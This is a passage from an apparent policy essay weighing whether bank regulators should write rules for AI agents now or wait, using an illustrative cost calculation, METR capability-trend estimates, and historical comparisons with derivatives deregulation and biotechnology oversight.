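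*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge didn't consider the dilemma insurmountable. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars quote the dilemma but neglect Collingridge's remedies, such as keeping several technical options open, choosing systems that tolerate error, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. For a bank, that might mean having a contract that lets it change suppliers and enough staff to take over from the AI agent. A supervisor can ask for both without knowing how the technology will develop.

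### The choice as a sum

Waiting pays if the expected cost of a bad rule now is greater than the expected harm in the interval plus the added cost of acting late:

p × B > H + L

Here p is the chance that a rule written today would be bad, and B is the damage a bad rule would do before somebody corrected it. H is the harm during the wait that a rule would have prevented. L is the extra burden of acting late, such as having to rebuild systems that are by then in wide use.

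Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator is deciding whether to wait two years before telling banks how to test AI agents. It estimates a 40% chance that a rule written today would be bad, and that a bad rule would waste $500 million on pointless tests and delayed tools, so the expected cost of acting now is $200 million. If it waits, mistakes that a rule would have stopped cost $60 million a year, or $120 million over the two years, and fixing agents already in use adds $40 million. Waiting therefore costs $160 million, which is $40 million less than acting now.

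| Assumption changed | Acting now | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200m | $160m | Wait |
| A bad rule is hard to repeal and costs $1 billion | $400m | $160m | Wait |
| The regulator soon corrects a bad rule, so it costs $150m | $60m | $160m | Act |
| A rule written after two years still has a 20% chance of being bad | $200m | $260m | Act |
| Each year carries a 1% chance of a $5 billion failure that a rule would have prevented | $200m | $260m | Act |

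The case for waiting is stronger for a statute than for guidance, because a legislature has to amend a statute to correct a mistake, while an agency can reissue guidance by itself. Non-binding guidance also prevents less harm than a binding rule, because a careless bank can ignore it, but bad guidance does less damage for the same reason. The reduction in damage is probably larger, since a bank will drop a principle that proves useless and keep one that helps.

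The first calculation is also based on the assumption that waiting two years would produce a good rule. If waiting reduces the chance of a bad rule only from 40% to 20%, it costs $160 million and the improvement is worth $100 million. A regulator that waits therefore needs a plan for learning how to write a better rule.

Rare disasters are the hardest part to estimate. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in closely connected systems the harms of delay often multiply, while the burdens of early precautions only add up. In the invented example, acting now is the better choice if the yearly chance of the $5 billion failure is above 0.4%. Nobody has the data to distinguish 0.4% from 0.2%, so two sensible officials could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether to wait.

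### What can change in 201 days

METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, estimates that AI "time horizons" double about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly software work.

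The agencies published their exclusion on 17 April, and the OCC issued its framework for examiners on 4 November, 201 days or about 6.6 months later. At METR's rate, the growth over that period is

2^(6.6 / 3.6) ≈ 3.6 times

If the best model in April could manage tasks of seven and a half hours, the best model in November would manage tasks of about 27 hours, or more than three working days.

Defenders of waiting can say that a detailed test written in April for an agent that drafts replies would have been out of date by November, when the agent could handle the whole complaint. If this raises the chance of a bad rule from 40% to 50% in the invented example, the cost of acting now rises to $250 million. Critics can answer that banks will have given agents longer and riskier jobs in the meantime. If the yearly harm doubles from $60 million to $120 million in the second year, waiting costs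 $220 million instead of $160 million, more than the original $200 million for acting. With both changes, waiting costs $30 million less than acting.

Speed alone therefore doesn't settle whether to wait, though it is a reason to publish general expectations before detailed tests, as Singapore did.

The estimate of 3.6 times is rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's figures and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, which here would mean growth of between 3.2 and 4.1 times. The horizons were much less certain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that tenfold increases can differ in difficulty, since going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of that irregularity lies below half an hour, so it matters less for current models.

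A bigger concern is that the figures may not describe ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Handling a bank's complaints is probably at least as messy as a laboratory's research, so the work a bank could safely give an agent may have grown by much less than 3.6 times between April and November.

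### Derivatives: a market that Congress left alone

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. It is "over-the-counter" if two parties agree it privately instead of trading it on an exchange. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), asked the public whether the over-the-counter market needed new rules. The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission objected to her asking, and Congress stopped the CFTC from acting for about six months. Long-Term Capital Management, a large hedge fund with huge derivative positions, had nearly collapsed that September. By Cortez's account, a shock like that should have revived interest in regulation, but it did not.

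The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 then removed most over-the-counter derivatives between large, sophisticated parties from the CFTC's oversight and barred states from applying their gambling laws to them. Its supporters had a serious argument that, under the old law, a court might have declared some of these contracts illegal and therefore void, and the business might have moved to London.

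The contracts that did the most damage in 2008 were credit default swaps, in which the seller pays the buyer if a borrower defaults. The market for them was small when Congress passed the act, but the debt they covered grew from about $6 trillion at the end of 2004 to $58 trillion three years later. The insurer AIG sold these swaps on mortgage securities without the reserves that ordinary insurance would have required. When the securities lost value, its customers demanded collateral it didn't have, and the government committed more than $180 billion to rescue it.

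In 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had created to explain the crisis, called the 2000 act a key turning point toward it, but only six of the ten commissioners signed the report. Peter Wallison, one of the dissenters, blamed government housing policy and considered AIG an exception, noting that when Lehman Brothers failed, the swaps written on its debt settled for only about $5 billion. The other three dissenters listed many causes, beginning with a credit bubble. The act's effect is also open to doubt, because the CFTC had already exempted many swaps in 1993 and AIG had a federal supervisor who could have asked harder questions.

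On this evidence, the act probably didn't cause the crisis, but it helped AIG build a position that made the crisis worse. It also fits the argument about delay fairly well. Congress excluded a whole category before the most dangerous product in it had matured, and didn't bring most of the market under regulation until the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. "Agentic AI" is a similar category, because agents aren't yet doing most of what they will do in banks. The comparison is limited, though, because the 2000 act restricted regulators and removed some of the older law, whereas the bank agencies can withdraw their footnote whenever they like, and general duties still apply.

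### Biotechnology: old laws for a new technique

In 1986 the Reagan White House took the opposite course with genetic engineering. Its Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology stated that existing laws were mostly adequate and that agencies should evaluate the product regardless of the technique used to make it. The FDA oversaw food and drugs, the Department of Agriculture oversaw plants that might be pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency oversaw pesticides and some microbes.

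Companies had rules to work with from the start, and farmers adopted genetically engineered crops quickly. Engineered varieties now cover more than 90% of American land planted with maize, soybeans and cotton. In 2016, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that food from these crops was less safe than other food. It isn't clear how much the framework contributed to this safety record. The crops may have been safe regardless, and disease patterns were no different in western Europe, which wrote separate laws and grew very few engineered crops.

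Old definitions caused the trouble. The Department of Agriculture could regulate engineered crops only if they involved plant pests, which covered many early crops because their developers had used genes from a bacterium that counts as one. In 2011 the department accepted that a herbicide-resistant lawn grass fell outside its rules because its makers had used no plant pest, even though the grass could cause the same problems either way. For animals, the old law was too broad. The FDA treated the altered DNA in a fast-growing salmon as a veterinary drug and didn't approve the fish until 2015, about twenty years after its developers first approached the agency.

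Controls also sometimes failed. In 2000 StarLink, a maize that regulators had approved only as animal feed, turned up in taco shells, and manufacturers recalled hundreds of products. But the agencies already had authority over the maize, so they could act without waiting for Congress. Later administrations updated the framework in 1992 and 2017. Applying old law to biotechnology produced some silly results, but officials could fix them one at a time.

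### Between acting and waiting

A regulator can make a rule temporary by giving it a sunset date, when it lapses unless renewed. This limits the harm a bad rule can do. If an exclusion has a sunset date, the technology returns to the framework unless officials explain why it should stay out. The bank agencies, for instance, could have excluded agents until the end of 2027. But dates can slip. Congress followed its six-month stop on the CFTC with a lasting exclusion, and the EU has already postponed the start of its high-risk AI duties. Fast progress also makes it hard to choose how long a rule or exclusion should last. At METR's rate, even 18 months would bring five doublings, a 32-fold increase.

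Interim application means using the old framework until a better one is ready, which is roughly what the 1986 policy did. The bank agencies could have kept the parts that work for a language model, such as the inventory and independent challenge, and suspended the review of its theory. Banks would have spent some money on procedures they later had to replace. But they would have had a common starting point, and the agencies would have learned from examinations which parts caused trouble.

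In a sandbox, a few firms try a product on a limited number of customers while a regulator watches and collects the results. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016, and the FDA's TEMPO pilot is similar. Sandboxes are good for learning, but the firms that volunteer are likely to be more careful than average, and a small trial won't reveal a fault that appears only when thousands of firms rely on the same model. Firms may also have little reason to join. An American bank can already launch a chatbot without entering a sandbox, so joining would bring it more scrutiny and little benefit.

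*Regulation of Emerging Risks* proposes a stricter approach, a temporary ban during which the agency organises experiments. Biologists did much the same in the 1970s. They paused some gene-splicing work in 1974, and the National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. The pause worked partly because few laboratories could do the experiments. It is far too late to pause chatbots, and doing so would hurt the people they help. A supervisor could still hold back one narrow use, such as agents that send large, irreversible payments without approval, while it oversees tests at a few banks.

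For most other uses in banks, applying the existing principles in the interim, with a review date, looks better than the April exclusion. The principles were already written and banks knew them. Regulators could have limited the harm from a mistake by promising not to punish honest departures from the principles.
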